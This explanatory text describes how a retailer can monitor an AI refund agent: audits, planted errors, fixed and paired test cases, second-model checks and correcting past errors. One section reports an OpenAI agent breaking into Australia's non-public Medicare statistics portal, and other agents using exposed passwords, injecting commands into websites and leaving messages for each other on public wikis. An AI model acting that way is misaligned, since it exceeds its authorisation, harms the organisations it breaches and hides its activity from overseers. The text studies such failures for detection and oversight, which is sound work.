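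The guidance, however, sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. The Federal Reserve expects it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, and leaves banks to choose their own controls for them. If a large bank ran the refund agent, the guidance would probably cover the statistical detector that scores the agent's decisions, but not the agent itself.

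### Complaints and appeals

Complaints are easy to collect because customers choose the cases themselves, but this also makes them a biased sample. Suppose that 1% of refused customers who paid by prepaid card complain, compared with 5% of other refused customers, perhaps because prepaid customers have less money at stake or find the form hard to use. The retailer then receives three complaints a day about prepaid cards and 185 about other refusals. Prepaid customers account for 7.5% of refusals, even if we count only the wrong ones, but only 1.6% of complaints. In a chart of complaints by payment type, the agent would appear to treat prepaid customers unusually well.

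The share of appeals that succeed is more informative. If a clerk decides each appeal afresh and reverses nine of the 185 but all three of the prepaid ones, the difference is visible within a few days, even if few people complain.

To hear from customers who do not complain, the retailer can phone a few randomly chosen customers whom the agent refused and ask what happened. These calls will still miss some errors, because the customer does not know about them or has no reason to mention them. For example, few customers will report being paid twice what they were owed.

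### Planted errors and fixed test cases

The random audit depends on reviewers who can recognise a systematic error. The retailer can test them with planted errors, as in the alert queue. For the audit, it changes correct approvals to refusals on grounds the policy does not allow, and mixes these into the 20 daily cases. If the reviewers recognise only 70% of the planted errors, every error rate estimated from the audit needs to be divided by 0.7. After 300 cases without an error, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 1.4% instead of 1%.

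Fixed test cases check the agent instead of the reviewers. The retailer collects 200 old requests, has the owner of the returns policy decide the correct answers, and runs the requests through the agent every night without paying anyone. The answers must come from the policy because, if the retailer used the agent's launch decisions instead, an agent that wrongly refused prepaid cards at launch would pass every night by continuing to refuse them.

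The results also need to be split by type of request, because a good overall score can hide frequent errors on a rare type. If the 200 requests follow the usual mix, ten of them involve prepaid cards. An agent that gets six of those wrong and everything else right scores 97% overall but only 40% on prepaid cards.

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes grouping test cases by risk for this reason, setting a separate pass mark for each group and blocking any model update that fails one. It also recommends that companies repeat the tests when they have changed nothing themselves, in case the supplier has altered the model. The paper tests the idea on seven Claude models with 25 programming prompts, running each three to five times. Code for databases and logins stayed stable from model to model, but structured output, such as data in a fixed format, got worse in several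 ways that an overall score could have hidden.

One database function passed all its tests one day and failed one the next, using the same model. Chishti and colleagues suspect an unannounced change by the supplier, but ordinary randomness could also explain it, since they saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another. They call their small study exploratory and acknowledge that their test cases cover only the failures they anticipated. The refund team would have the same problem with prepaid cards, so it should turn every error the random audit finds into a new test case.

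### Paired cases

A paired test can show whether payment type itself affects the agent's decisions or whether prepaid customers make weaker claims. The retailer submits each of 20 valid claims twice in a test environment, once with a credit card and once with a prepaid card, and keeps everything else the same. Suppose the agent approves both versions of two claims, only the credit-card version of 17, and neither version of one. The strength of the claims cannot explain those 17 differences.

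Paired tests need few cases because the two versions of a claim share everything that makes it easy or hard. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* makes the same point about testing two systems on the same items, where analysing the difference on each item leaves less uncertainty than comparing the two systems' overall scores. The retailer should also submit some identical pairs to measure how often the agent makes different decisions on the same claim.

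Pairs need careful preparation, because if the changed version still mentions "my credit card" in the customer's message, the agent may react to the contradiction rather than to the new means of payment. A difference between the two decisions is not always an error, since the policy may lawfully treat two means of payment differently. Like stratified sampling, a paired test covers only the features that somebody thought to include.

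### A second decision

The most expensive check is to decide cases twice. Having a second clerk decide a case without seeing the agent's decision costs as much as any other review, so the retailer can afford it for only a few cases. A second language model could decide all 10,000 requests for perhaps $200 a day, at the two cents a session assumed earlier, and reviewers would read the cases where it disagrees with the agent. This helps only if the second model does not make the same mistakes as the agent.

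Models often make the same mistakes, even when they have different makers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

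Buying the second model from another company helps only a little. Among the 71 models, after allowing for accuracy, two from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2.2 percentage points more often than other pairs. In the larger set, sharing a company added 6.6 points and sharing an architecture added another 7.6. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies, so a retailer that buys the two best models may get two that tend to make the same errors.

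Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The graders overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, because a grader that makes the same mistake as the model marks the wrong answer as right. The researchers recommend checking each pairing of grader and model against correct answers.

The 60% figure measures how often two wrong answers match, so it does not apply directly to refunds, where the decision is yes or no and two wrong answers always match. The retailer needs to know how often the second model errs on decisions the agent got wrong. Suppose the second model also gets 3.5% of all decisions wrong. If its errors were independent of the agent's, it would repeat about ten of the 300 wrong refusals and disagree with the other 290. If it repeated 90% of them, there would be 30 disagreements, still enough for reviewers to notice when they group them by payment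 type. If both models misread the policy in the same way, there would be no disagreements.

The retailer can estimate this share by giving the second model the wrong refusals that the random audit found. Agreement between the two models does not prove that a decision was right. Two models with independent 3.5% error rates would also disagree on nearly 700 cases a day, so the reviewers would have to sample a few from each group.

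### How OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, US time, an agent inside OpenAI was looking up government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria and had trouble finding the figures. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), it then got into the non-public part of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, where it ran commands and retrieved internal files. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent reached anybody's medical records.

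OpenAI learned of this in August from a review of earlier training and evaluation runs. It had begun the review after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, to look for other organisations they might have affected. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the review spanned "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and that the security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 55 days after it happened. OpenAI took another 29 days to tell the agency that runs the portal, in an email to a public address for security tips, and the agency's staff noticed the email about 36 hours later.

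The victim did not know about the breach, so it had not complained. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the prime minister as saying that investigators would also ask why government systems had failed to detect the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

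It is unclear from these accounts whether any monitor examined the session in June and passed it, so the case is weak evidence against any particular kind of detector. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have caught the activity and paged a team for urgent review, but that is the company's own judgement, made after it had studied the case. It is safer to conclude that a known incident prompted the search and that surviving records made it possible. If OpenAI had deleted its records after 30 days, a search in August would have found nothing from June.

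The search also depended on how OpenAI described the problem. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that the company first saw the Hugging Face attack mainly as a security matter, and later concluded that its models had resorted to unapproved methods to solve hard tasks. The wider review has turned up agents that used exposed passwords and injected commands into websites. It has also turned up agents that left messages for each other on public wikis, which a search limited to attacks like the one on Hugging Face would have missed.

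Searching old records on this scale is expensive. Information Age reports that OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models read about 50 petabytes of data, and that it has notified more than 100 organisations. The review goes back to November 2025, according to the Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

Early findings may also need revision. The email to the Australian agency said there was no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, but OpenAI's statement later that month, as IT-Online reproduces it, lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved.

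### Correcting the error

Once the retailer understands the refund error, it should search its log for every earlier case with the same cause. If the agent has been running for 100 days, it has wrongly refused about 30,000 claims worth $2.4 million. Searching only for the condition somebody noticed first could miss some of them. For example, if the agent refuses refunds to prepaid cards because customers no longer have them, it may also refuse customers who have closed the bank account they paid from, and a search for "prepaid" would not find those cases.

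Some of the refused prepaid claims were invalid, so the retailer cannot simply pay them all. It can rerun the old requests through the corrected agent, have reviewers check a sample of the new decisions against the policy, and pay the claims that pass. It should contact those customers itself, since most never complained.

A 30-day baseline also contains 9,000 of the wrong refusals. The retailer should replace them with the checked decisions from the rerun, which gives control limits of about 61.6% and 64.4%. If the retailer only deleted them, the remaining decisions would have an approval rate of 61.9%. The corrected agent approves 63%, so the control chart would raise a false alarm about one day in four. The error may also remain in rules that a program extracted from past sessions, in a verifier's training labels and in the sample of acceptable sessions used to set the alert threshold.

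When the corrected agent starts work, the jump in approvals should trigger an alarm on any control chart that still uses the old history. That alarm is a good sign, because if the approval rate stays at 60%, the correction has probably not taken effect. The session detector may cause more trouble. If it flags half of the 300 newly approved prepaid claims, reviewers will get 150 alerts a day and have time for only 80.

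The retailer can send the new approvals to a separate queue for two weeks and have reviewers read a random 20 of them each day, using the time they normally spend on the random audit. Raising the threshold for every decision would hide other errors, and exempting prepaid cards would invite fraud. By the end of the two weeks, the agent will have handled about 4,200 more of these claims. If the sample shows that the approvals were right, the retailer can add the claims to the baseline, close the queue, and return the 20 daily reviews to decisions that raised no alert.
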